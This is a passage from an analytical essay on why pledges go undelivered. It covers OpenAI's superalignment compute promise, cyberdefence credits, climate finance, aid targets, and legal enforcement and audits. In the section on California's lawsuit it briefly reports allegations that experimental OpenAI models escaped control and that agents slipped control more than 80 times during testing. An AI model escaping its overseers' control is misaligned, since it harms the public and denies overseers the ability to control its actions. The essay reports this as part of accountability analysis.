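| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 (1%) | 100 (0.3%) | 100 (0.1%) | 1,700 (0.6%) | 2,000 |

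The first reading gives the team four times as much compute as either of the others, but that is still only 2% of the compute the company has over the four years, compared with 0.5% for the others. Under at least one other reading, the team could receive another 500 chips every year and keep the earlier ones, for a total of 5,000 chip-years.

Tripling is close to what happened. Friar put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats these as year-end figures. If OpenAI had no more than 0.2 gigawatts in July 2023, the full 20% was at most 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. The share is smaller still in terms of calculations, because the chips improved as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year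 in 2024 and 2025, which would bring the 20% down to about 1.3%. (If "secured" included chips on order, all these shares would be higher.)

This growth makes it harder to judge the 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute that the team reportedly received. With threefold annual growth, 5% of the July 2023 stock would have been about 2% of the total by May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team. If the reported figure was a share of the total at that point, it may have been close to what the 5% reading required. But the required share would have averaged about 3.3% over the team's ten months, so OpenAI would probably have fallen short overall.

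OpenAI was on schedule when it disbanded the team if its promise let it leave most of the compute until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. OpenAI's research chief said in September 2026 that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety work, and 5% of 1.9 gigawatts is more than twice the largest amount possible under the 0.04-gigawatt figure. A determined defender could argue that OpenAI is now exceeding its promise, although that compute includes monitoring of current models, which is a poor fit for a promise about superintelligence.

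The late-delivery reading is implausible. Executives repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, so the researchers had not chosen to wait. OpenAI also closed the team before the end of its first year, so the main recipient was gone before most of the compute was supposedly due. Readers in 2023 had no reason to expect such a schedule either. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a sceptical and detailed commentary on the announcement, called the 20% "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

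### A billion dollars at OpenAI's prices

The $1 billion cyberdefence pledge of September 2026 is better specified in some ways. It has a sum, a list of intended recipients such as water utilities and community banks, and a timeframe, as OpenAI aims for recipients to use it up within six months. Its main weakness is the unit in which the sum is counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as credits, access and training, not cash, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products.

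OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the company's $1 billion commitment in two ways. In the opening summary, the commitment covers access to OpenAI's cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. Later, it covers only access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cyberdefence service ("$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access"). The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI values the access or how large the subsidy is.

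Suppose a utility uses tools that would cost an ordinary customer $100,000, the list price, and that cost the company $30,000 to run.

| Invented offer | List price of the use | Discount | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $100,000 | $100,000 | spends $30,000 |
| Half price | $100,000 | $50,000 | earns $20,000 |

If the company counted the full list price of everything used, it could sell to 10,000 such utilities at half price, report a billion dollars of support and make a $200 million profit. If it counted only the discounts, it would have to sell to 20,000 of them to report the same amount. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell which method the company used, and couldn't tell from either one whether the company had given anything up.

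List price can be close to the real cost, though. When a company has spare chips, free use costs it little more than electricity and support. When every chip is busy, each hour given to a water utility is an hour that a paying customer can't buy, and the cost approaches the full $100,000. OpenAI says it is short of compute, so it could fairly argue for a figure near the top of the range when the use displaces a sale, but not when a utility pays half price for capacity nobody else wanted.

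The value to the recipient may be different again. A small utility with no security staff may be unable to act on the flaws a model finds, which is presumably why OpenAI included training. If the access helps a utility avoid a serious attack, it could be worth far more than list price.

A company could value its gift honestly and still count help it would have given anyway. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) announced the first organisations in an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. By September, some 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. If OpenAI moved some of them onto subsidised terms, it could count their use towards the billion, although they would be doing the same work as before at a lower price.

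Much of the pledge may well be new. The earlier support OpenAI cites in the announcement was an offer of up to $1 million to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems, a thousandth of the new sum. OpenAI would have to relabel a great deal of existing help to make up the difference. But it already had other discounts for public bodies. A week after the pledge, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered every verified government body in the United States a version of Daybreak at half the standard price. OpenAI wrote that this "builds upon" the billion-dollar commitment, but didn't say whether the discounts count towards it. If they do, ordinary purchases by government departments could supply a large part of the total.

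Individual organisations can't claim a share either. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* tells applicants that filling in the form doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or a timeline. That is normal for a grant programme, but it means the promise is to the public in general, who can't see the credits.

### Climate finance and the 0.7% target

If vague wording is a major cause of delivery gaps, precise pledges should be delivered more fully. Two older promises by rich countries give a rough test.

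In the *Copenhagen Accord* of 2009, developed countries committed to "a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The accord specified the amount and the year but not each country's share, and the money could come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private". Governments described $30 billion for 2010–2012 as "new and additional", but did not describe the $100 billion that way.

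The OECD has tracked progress toward the $100 billion climate finance goal since 2015, at the donors' request. Its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts climate finance at $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a method note for Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), puts the real value in 2024 at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion.

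Most of the difference comes from loans. The official total counts a loan at face value, although the borrower has to repay it. Oxfam counts only the grant equivalent, the part the lender in effect gives away by charging below-market rates. A loan at market rates has a grant equivalent of about zero. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* reports that loans made up $69 billion of the $106 billion in public finance in 2024.

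Oxfam also discounts projects that serve other purposes. In its low estimate, it counts 30% of a project if the donor marked climate action as a secondary aim and 85% if it was the main aim. If a donor lent $100 million to a project with climate as a secondary aim, and the loan's grant element was 40%, Oxfam would count $12 million in its low estimate. The donor would report $50 million if it classed half the project as climate finance and used the loan's face value.

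Counting private money also affects the total. According to the OECD, the private finance that governments mobilised rose by $7.6 billion in 2024, to $30.5 billion. Since the total rose by only $3.9 billion, the rest must have fallen by about $3.7 billion. The $106 billion in public finance would have met the goal on its own, but without private finance the total would have fallen.

Both totals could be correct. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the method developed countries agreed on, but argue that this method overstates how much those countries give up. Oxfam campaigns for more grants and has an interest in a low figure, while donors have an interest in a high one. The delivery gap for 2024 was between $55.5 billion and $67.5 billion by Oxfam's method, which donors never accepted, and there was no gap by the official method.

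Because the target set a clear amount and a clear year, the loose definition did not hide every failure. On the official count, rich countries delivered $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, so they missed their own target in both years, even under the rules that favoured them most.

The other promise is older and much better defined. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on economically advanced countries to give 0.7% of national income as aid by the middle of the decade. The OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* explains that the target built on a definition of aid that donors had agreed the year before. Anyone can check a country's performance by dividing its published aid figure by its published national income.

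Most donor countries miss the target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. In 2025 the members and associates of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor countries, gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to Knowledge4Policy's *OECD Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Reaching 0.7% would have taken about $470 billion. OECD (2026) lists only four of 34 members above the target: Norway at 1.03%, Luxembourg at 0.99%, Sweden at 0.85% and Denmark at 0.72%. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026, according to the DAC-CSO Reference Group's *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*.

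So a precise measure makes it easy to see when governments fail to pay, but it does not make them pay, and most have fallen short for half a century. This is only limited evidence against vagueness as a general explanation for delivery gaps, because the 0.7% target is an exact number but the commitment to reach it is weakly worded. Under the resolution, as quoted in Development Initiatives' *0.7% aid target*, each country "will exert its best efforts" to reach the target, and the United States said it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables. Later accounts often drop the "best efforts" qualification. The explanatory notes to Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015) describe the resolution as having "committed" all economically advanced countries to the target. Podcasters and newspapers similarly overstated OpenAI's 20% pledge.

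The climate goal is also easier to meet, because a government can meet part of it with loans that it expects to get back, or by reclassifying projects in its aid budget. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) projected that planned aid cuts would reduce public climate finance from $95.3 billion in 2022 to between $73 billion and $79 billion in 2025, which shows how much aid and public climate finance overlap. Donors may have met the climate goal partly because its loose wording made it cheaper to meet.

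### Whether pledgers choose to be vague

A pledger who already doubts that the money will arrive has good reason to avoid exact terms. Let p be the pledger's own estimate of the chance of delivering in full. A precise pledge earns goodwill R and costs B in reputation if it fails. A vague one earns somewhat less goodwill, r, but its failure costs only a fraction v of B, because the pledger can dispute what the promise meant. The pledger does better with the vague version when

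(1 − p)(1 − v)B > R − r

With invented values of R = 10, r = 8, B = 20 and v = 0.25, a pledger would choose vague wording whenever the chance of failure was above about 13%. Only confident pledgers would publish dates and amounts, so vague pledges would fail more often than precise ones even if the wording had no effect on delivery.

The OpenAI Foundation's record fits this pattern. It awarded the full $50 million it promised to community groups for 2026, a pledge with a sum and a year, but nobody can yet measure progress on its $25 billion pledge. The foundation may have delivered the $50 million because the terms were clear, but it may equally have set clear terms because that sum was easy to find.

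Economists who study cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can enforce, have a less cynical explanation for vague wording. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when a speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different, exact statements lose their credibility because the speaker would always be tempted to exaggerate. Only broad claims remain believable, and they get broader as the two sides' interests diverge. In their model, listeners understand this and discount what they hear. The reception of the 20% pledge suggests that real audiences often assume the most generous reading instead, which makes vagueness more useful to the speaker than the theory implies.

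According to the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economist Oliver Hart helped develop, no agreement can cover every future situation, so it matters who has the right to decide when something unforeseen comes up. OpenAI's pledge left every such decision to the executives who also needed the chips. They could have been sincere in July 2023, with no doubts or exaggeration, and still have settled each open question in their own favour afterwards.

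According to Kahn's source, OpenAI never told Leike privately how many chips to expect each quarter. Doing so would have carried very little risk to the company's reputation, whereas publishing an exact schedule would have carried some. If the source is right, either nobody had worked out the quarterly amounts or executives wanted to keep their options open inside the company too. The first seems more likely, given how hastily the pledged number appears to have been chosen. Either way, the vagueness itself probably did some harm, because the team had no agreed figure to take into budget meetings.

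Climate negotiators used loose terms again in 2024, though they had had fifteen years to see the trouble such terms cause. They set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". According to Kowalzig and colleagues, the decision leaves open what proportion those countries will provide, and whether voluntary contributions from developing countries count. The negotiators can't have overlooked the problem. Some governments may have preferred vague wording because they doubted that they would pay, but a text that nearly every country has to accept also tends to end up with words that each can read in its own way.

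### The case for leaving room

The best defence of loose wording is that nobody can know years ahead what research will need. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its priorities to "evolve substantially" and that it would probably add entirely new areas of research. A fixed quota of chips could have pushed the team to run experiments to use up compute rather than to learn something. Medical research funders felt a similar pressure to spend while the NIH budget was doubling.

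The team's own plan partly supports late delivery. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. Leike told Filan that recruiting AI scales better than recruiting people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run AI models. If the first stage worked, the team would therefore need most of its compute near the end. A schedule that began with 1% or 2% and rose steeply might have been sensible if the researchers had asked for it.

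But uncertainty about research is a much better reason to leave the use of the compute open than to leave the amount open. OpenAI deals with the same uncertainty when it buys chips. Friar describes contracts that are flexible about providers and types of hardware, with money committed in tranches as demand appears. A safety pledge could work the same way, with a yearly minimum, a larger reserve that the researchers can draw on when they are ready, and a deadline for the company to provide the rest.

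## No enforcement and no outside audit

A company can promise a yearly minimum and a deadline for its safety compute and still miss both. If no outsider can enforce the promise or check whether it was kept, the company will keep it only while that suits it. This explanation fits OpenAI's 20% pledge well, since departing staff and press leaks were the only outside check on it.

A pledger's incentives change between making a promise and paying. The promise brings good publicity and perhaps some new recruits, at no immediate cost. When payment is due, the pledger has already had those benefits and only the expense remains. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) mentions an example from politics. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes restrictive AI rules. According to the New York Times, they pledged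 another $25 million and then backed out. No legal consequence is publicly known.

Enforcement means a penalty for default, such as a fine or a court order to pay. Audit means that somebody finds out about the default. An external audit is a check of delivery by a party that the pledger does not control and that can see the accounts. Suppose paying would cost the pledger C, after subtracting whatever value it places on the work. Let q be the chance that outsiders learn of a default, L the damage to the pledger's reputation if they do, and F the penalty that would follow. A pledger who cares only about these costs pays when

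C < q(L + F)

In an invented example, paying costs $50 million and a known default does $20 million of damage to the pledger's reputation.

| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Expected cost of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither audit nor enforcement | 20% | none | $4 million |
| Audit only | 90% | none | $18 million |
| Enforcement only | 20% | $100 million | $24 million |
| Both | 90% | $100 million | $108 million |

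In this example, paying is cheaper than defaulting only if there is both an audit and the threat of a fine. But if the damage to reputation were $80 million, an audit alone would raise the cost of default to $72 million, and the pledger would pay even without the threat of a fine. How much enforcement a pledge needs therefore depends on how much being caught would hurt the pledger's reputation.

### When a charity can sue

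In most American states, a bare promise to give money is not a contract, because the donor gets nothing in return. Courts mainly enforce a charitable pledge if the charity promised something in exchange or suffered a loss by relying on the pledge. A few states enforce charitable pledges more readily.

Two well-known cases show how much the enforcement of a pledge depends on the details. In 1927 New York's highest court enforced a woman's $5,000 pledge to Allegheny College. She had paid $1,000 early and later withdrew her promise to pay the rest. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000 the college had taken on a duty to create the memorial fund she wanted, which was enough to make a bargain. In 1989 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue. The congregation had planned to turn a storage room into a library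 named after him, but had done little more than put the money in its budget.

Both charities at least had a promise made to them, whereas OpenAI promised its 20% to a research problem that its own employees were working on. A team inside a company can't sue the company as a separate party. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge might claim to have relied on it, but a court would be more likely to award lost pay than to order the company to provide chips.

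The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge has no named recipient either. Once the foundation signs a grant agreement with a laboratory, that laboratory can probably enforce it under contract law. If the pledge stalls before then, nobody has a claim.

A funder can choose to make its pledge legally binding. In England, a donor can sign a deed, which makes a promise enforceable even if the donor gets nothing in return. An American company could sign a contract with an outside research institute to supply a fixed amount of compute each quarter and pay damages if it fails to.

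### Suing over a misleading promise

Consumer-protection law is the only kind of law a state has used so far against a compute pledge. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state cites the 20% promise and alleges that OpenAI allocated only 1% to 2%.

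The New Yorker had published those figures two months earlier, so the lawsuit is probably not independent evidence of the shortfall. The Florida Attorney General claims "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements, but makes the other allegations only "upon information and belief". That wording is ordinary at the start of a case, but it also illustrates the audit problem, which is that hardly anyone outside OpenAI can see whether it delivered what it publicly promised.

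If Florida's case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its allocation records, which could also help settle whether executives ever meant to keep the pledge. But a broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive, so Florida would probably have to show that the statement was misleading when OpenAI made it, or that OpenAI kept benefiting from it after deciding not to deliver. The state would also need to connect the statement to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's research budget. Even a complete victory would come too late for the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has already disbanded.

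California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, is about safeguards. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

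A court order to improve monitoring would force OpenAI to devote compute to it, which would indirectly require some safety spending but do nothing for long-term alignment research. The same law could apply directly to safety spending if a company lied about it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when models misbehave. A state could call that statement false if OpenAI's budgets had not risen at all, but if they had risen a little, the two sides could dispute whether the increase was significant.

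The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

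In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents. The requests listed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, but not research budgets.

A subpoena gives a regulator more access than any journalist has, but the company can still resist. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered an inquiry about a cyberattack with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the complaint is accurate, an outsider without subpoena power who asked about chips would probably get even less.

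California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to making promises binding. It requires large AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it, and it bars misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. But the law sets no minimum for safety research. Companies' lawyers also have a reason to keep compute commitments out of the frameworks, since including them might well make them enforceable.

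Securities law protects investors from misleading statements about facts that matter to a company's value. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its shareholders could now sue over a false claim about moving 100 employees to safety work. The law also applies when a private company such as OpenAI sells shares. But it is poorly suited to enforcing a safety pledge, because investors must usually show that the false statement cost them money, and a company that quietly spends less on safety may be more profitable for years. Investors would have a much better case after an accident that the missing work could have prevented.

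### What tax filings leave out

The OpenAI Foundation's public annual tax return is the closest thing to a regular check on it. The return covers the nonprofit's grants and expenses, but not the company's spending on safety teams and chips. The nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018 and, according to WTOP News, $3.3 million for 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Most of the work had presumably moved into the business, whose spending the return did not itemise.

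The return can therefore help an outsider check the foundation's grants to safety researchers, but it can't show how much compute OpenAI gives them. The foundation prepares the return itself, so it isn't an external audit. False statements can bring penalties, but the tax authority does not compare each return with the filer's press releases.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. Such companies publish reports on the good they do, but a scholar of nonprofit accountability warns in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Conversation) that the board decides what goes into them. A board could fill a report with medical success stories and leave out the share of compute spent on alignment.

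### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware to approve its restructuring. They used that leverage to obtain commitments on governance and safety oversight, but none of the commitments sets a minimum for safety spending or compute.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a binding agreement that neither side can end alone, and the San Francisco courts can settle disputes over it. It does not include the $25 billion pledge that OpenAI made the same month. It also states that the parties have no other binding understandings on its subject, which makes it very hard to argue that the pledge was part of the deal.

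One paragraph could entitle the nonprofit to compute. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to AI models and related technology. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the board could decide that the nonprofit needs 5,000 chips for alignment research and require the company to supply them. The company could dispute whether the request was reasonable, but the text favours the nonprofit.

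The board shows no sign of making such a request. Most of its members also sit on the company's board, so the request would go largely to the same people. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified in 2026 that the company does the AI research and "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. His testimony appears in a progress report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on free resources because it could find no staff at the nonprofit who work on overseeing the company. The rating is tentative because the agreement setting out the details is not public.

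The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Both states secured authority for the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures and halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice. It could presumably require more monitoring before a release, which would use compute. But its power covers models and the risks they create, so it is an awkward way to fund research into systems that don't exist yet.

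OpenAI also has to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, and its leaders have to meet California's officials regularly. The memorandum doesn't require the report to include any particular figures. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a sale of control. An official who wanted to know how many chips the alignment researchers had received would have to ask at a meeting or send a subpoena. Delaware has begun to use subpoenas too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

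The undertakings offer a small test of whether dates and legal force help. OpenAI had a year to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months in, when Not For Private Gain examined its record, OpenAI had named nobody. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but suspects the aim was good publicity during the uproar over Hugging Face. A strict reader could still object, because California's text asks for a "current" director and Christiano was new. A board seat costs far less than a fifth of a company's chips, so this is weak evidence about expensive promises. Still, a deadline in a binding agreement gave critics something definite to check, and OpenAI met it.

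### The new audits

The audit provisions of 2026 concern safety practice too. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 cover how developers manage risk, so an auditor could find every required procedure in place at a company that had cut its alignment research by half.

Reuters reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to work with "independent auditors" in the White House accord of September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* calls the accord a voluntary "statement of principles" on "robust internal controls". Nobody can enforce it, and it sets no target for safety spending that an auditor could compare with the companies' accounts. The voluntary White House commitments of 2023 had an uneven record.

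In November, OpenAI announced that it was letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for working securely on site, resolving disputes and publishing findings. This is closer to an external audit than anything the Superalignment team had, although OpenAI can presumably stop inviting the assessors.

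Such assessors would be well placed to check a compute pledge. They would need a definition of alignment research and the company's records of how many chips each team used each quarter. Companies may object that publishing the totals would help competitors. An assessor could avoid this by publishing only whether the company had met its promised share, much as a financial auditor signs off on accounts without releasing every invoice.

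### Vaccine bonds and the Global Fund

The best comparison of pledges with and without legal force comes from global health. Since 2006, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has raised money for Gavi, an organisation that helps poorer countries pay for vaccines. Governments sign legally binding agreements to pay IFFIm fixed sums over many years, in some cases two decades. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those agreements, passes the proceeds to Gavi, and repays investors as the governments' instalments arrive.

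Suppose a government promises $10 million a year for ten years. IFFIm might sell bonds for $80 million now so that Gavi can buy vaccines immediately, with the remaining $20 million of the pledge covering interest and costs. If the government stopped paying, IFFIm would have less money to repay its bondholders. Credit-rating agencies watch for this, and the World Bank manages IFFIm's finances. Besides any embarrassment, the government would face a legal claim. It might also have to pay higher interest on its own borrowing, because many of IFFIm's investors lend to it too.

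The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria relies much more on embarrassment. Roughly every three years, it holds a conference where governments and private donors announce pledges, and it publishes what each has pledged and paid. Most donors could default without being sued, but they would have to meet the fund and the other donors again at the next conference.

| | IFFIm | Global Fund |
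|---|---|---|
| Nature of the pledge | legally binding agreement | mainly a political promise |
| Usual length | many years | three years |
| Who notices a missed payment | bondholders, rating agencies, World Bank | the fund, other donors, campaigners |
| Share paid | essentially all that has fallen due | more than 90% in most completed rounds |

Both figures in the last row have caveats. IFFIm's agreements let donors pay slightly less when certain poor countries fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund, and many instalments are not due until the 2030s. The Global Fund's figure changes with exchange rates and late payments. Its recent record is also worse. Donors pledged about $15.7 billion for 2023–2025, but in mid-2025 the fund cut roughly $1.4 billion from grants already under way because it could no longer count on receiving all the money.

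The comparison supports the explanation less strongly than one might expect. The Global Fund can't sue for its pledges, yet it has usually collected most of them, much better than the disaster conferences, where donors paid roughly half to two-thirds. Tracking alone can't explain the difference, since the Haiti pledges were tracked too. The Global Fund's regular conferences probably matter more, because a donor that defaults damages a relationship it expects to continue, whereas a donor to a one-off appeal may never face the same people again.

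Congress generally limits the United States to a third of all contributions to the Global Fund, so every dollar that other donors fail to pay can reduce the American contribution by up to 50 cents. This gives the other donors a further reason to press each other to pay, and gives campaigners an easy argument.

Making a pledge legally binding seems to help most when a donor's circumstances change. IFFIm kept receiving its instalments through the 2008 financial crisis and several rounds of aid cuts. Non-binding pledges are easier to drop at such times, because a finance ministry looking for savings will start with money it doesn't legally owe.

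OpenAI's 20% pledge resembled neither arrangement. It had no outside lender and no published record of payments, and OpenAI would not have to ask the same audience for anything three years later.

### Three doubts about binding pledges

The donors who sign binding agreements may be the ones who would have paid anyway. If so, IFFIm's record reflects who joined it, and forcing reluctant pledgers to sign would achieve much less. Italy offers one check because it made both binding and non-binding promises. It pledged €130 million to the Global Fund for each of 2009 and 2010 and did not pay at the time, yet no default on its IFFIm agreement came to light in those years. Italy seems to have treated the two promises differently while under the same financial strain.

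Italy is only one country, and it may have cared more about vaccines. A better test would compare many governments' binding and non-binding pledges for the same purpose during the same budget crisis. Until then, the selection objection weakens the case for enforcement but doesn't defeat it.

Audits can also reveal gaps without closing them. For half a century, anyone has been able to check aid spending against the 0.7% target, and most governments still miss it. Fortune revealed in 2024 that OpenAI hadn't delivered the compute it promised, but OpenAI didn't restore the team or publish its figures. In the formula's terms, outsiders learned of the default, but L was too small to matter.

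Publicity can still lead to enforcement later. Florida could hardly have alleged that OpenAI delivered 1% to 2% if former staff had not talked to reporters. But the leaks came out only after OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team, while an audit can arrive in time to act on it. An independent report after the first quarter might have helped the team's researchers get more chips at the next budget meeting.

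The most serious worry about binding terms is that donors will pledge less. The United States has been the Global Fund's largest donor but has never joined IFFIm, partly because Congress has to appropriate the money first. A facility that accepts only binding pledges therefore loses its largest potential donor.

AI companies have treated promises about conduct similarly. OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found the new document weaker. For example, the older one provides for working with outside evaluators, while the new one states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it releases. OpenAI kept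 the voluntary framework in force but was careful about which promises could bring a fine.

Companies also weaken unenforceable promises after making them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. The companies made those commitments when the thresholds were far off, and the commitments became harder to keep as models approached them.

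A smaller binding pledge can be worth more than a larger loose one. If a funder has a 40% chance of delivering $100 million and otherwise delivers nothing, the pledge is worth $40 million on average. A binding promise of $50 million is worth more, even though it makes a weaker headline. It also lets a laboratory offer contracts longer than a few months. The advantage disappears if the funder would promise only $30 million under binding terms, and nobody has good data on how much AI companies or foundations would reduce their pledges.

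A lack of enforcement also can't explain why a pledger wants to default. The OpenAI Foundation kept its $50 million promise to community groups, and companies moved staff and compute to safety in 2026, without a legal duty to provide any particular amount. Weak enforcement matters when something else, such as a shortage of chips, has made the promise harder to keep. It then removes an obstacle to default, which makes it a real but secondary cause.

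Even a perfectly drafted agreement gives the recipient only a claim on the donor's money. If the donor is insolvent, the recipient has to wait with the other creditors, and grantees who have already been paid may have to return the money, as some recipients of FTX Future Fund grants discovered.

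## Pledges that depend on the donor's wealth

The FTX Future Fund left awards unpaid because the fortune behind it collapsed, even though it had plenty of applicants and its staff gave money away quickly. A pledge that depends on the donor's wealth can go unpaid even when the donor is willing and the researchers are ready to start, because the donor can't yet sell the asset, the asset has lost its value, or the donor never really owned it.

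If the donor's wealth explains why pledges go undelivered, delivery should depend on the price of the donor's assets and when the donor can sell them. Funders with large, diversified endowments should then pay more promptly than founders whose money is in one company.

A fall in share price affects pledges of dollars and pledges of shares differently. Suppose a donor owns 10 million shares worth $100 each, and the price then falls to $40. If the donor promised $800 million, the shares are now worth only $400 million in total, and at least half the pledge will go unpaid. If the donor promised 80% of the shares, the donor can still deliver all 8 million, so there is no delivery gap, but charities get $320 million when they may have planned for $800 million.

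### From shares to a grant

Employees of a young company usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and can't give away shares that haven't vested. While the company is private, it can also restrict sales, so staff may have to wait for a tender offer to sell. In a tender offer, the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares at a set price.

A public listing creates a market for the shares, but existing holders normally sign lock-up agreements that bar them from selling for months, to prevent a sudden rush of sales. Executives often face further limits because they know the company's results before investors do.

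American tax law gives founders reasons to wait until their shares are listed and then to give slowly. A donor who gives away listed shares can generally deduct their full market value and never pays tax on the gain. If the shares are unlisted and go to a private foundation, the donor can usually deduct only their original cost, which for a founder is close to nothing. The law also caps the deduction for donated shares at 20% or 30% of the donor's income each year, depending on the recipient, and lets the donor carry any excess forward for only five years. A founder with billions in shares and a modest income therefore saves more tax by spreading gifts over many years.

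Once the shares are in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, someone has to sell them, choose recipients and pay the grants. A delay at this stage does not depend on whether the donor could sell the shares.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried became a billionaire through FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange he founded. In February 2022 his philanthropic foundation launched the Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, including $10 million to HelixNano, a vaccine startup. It found projects through open applications as well as through outside experts, who were given budgets from which to recommend grants.

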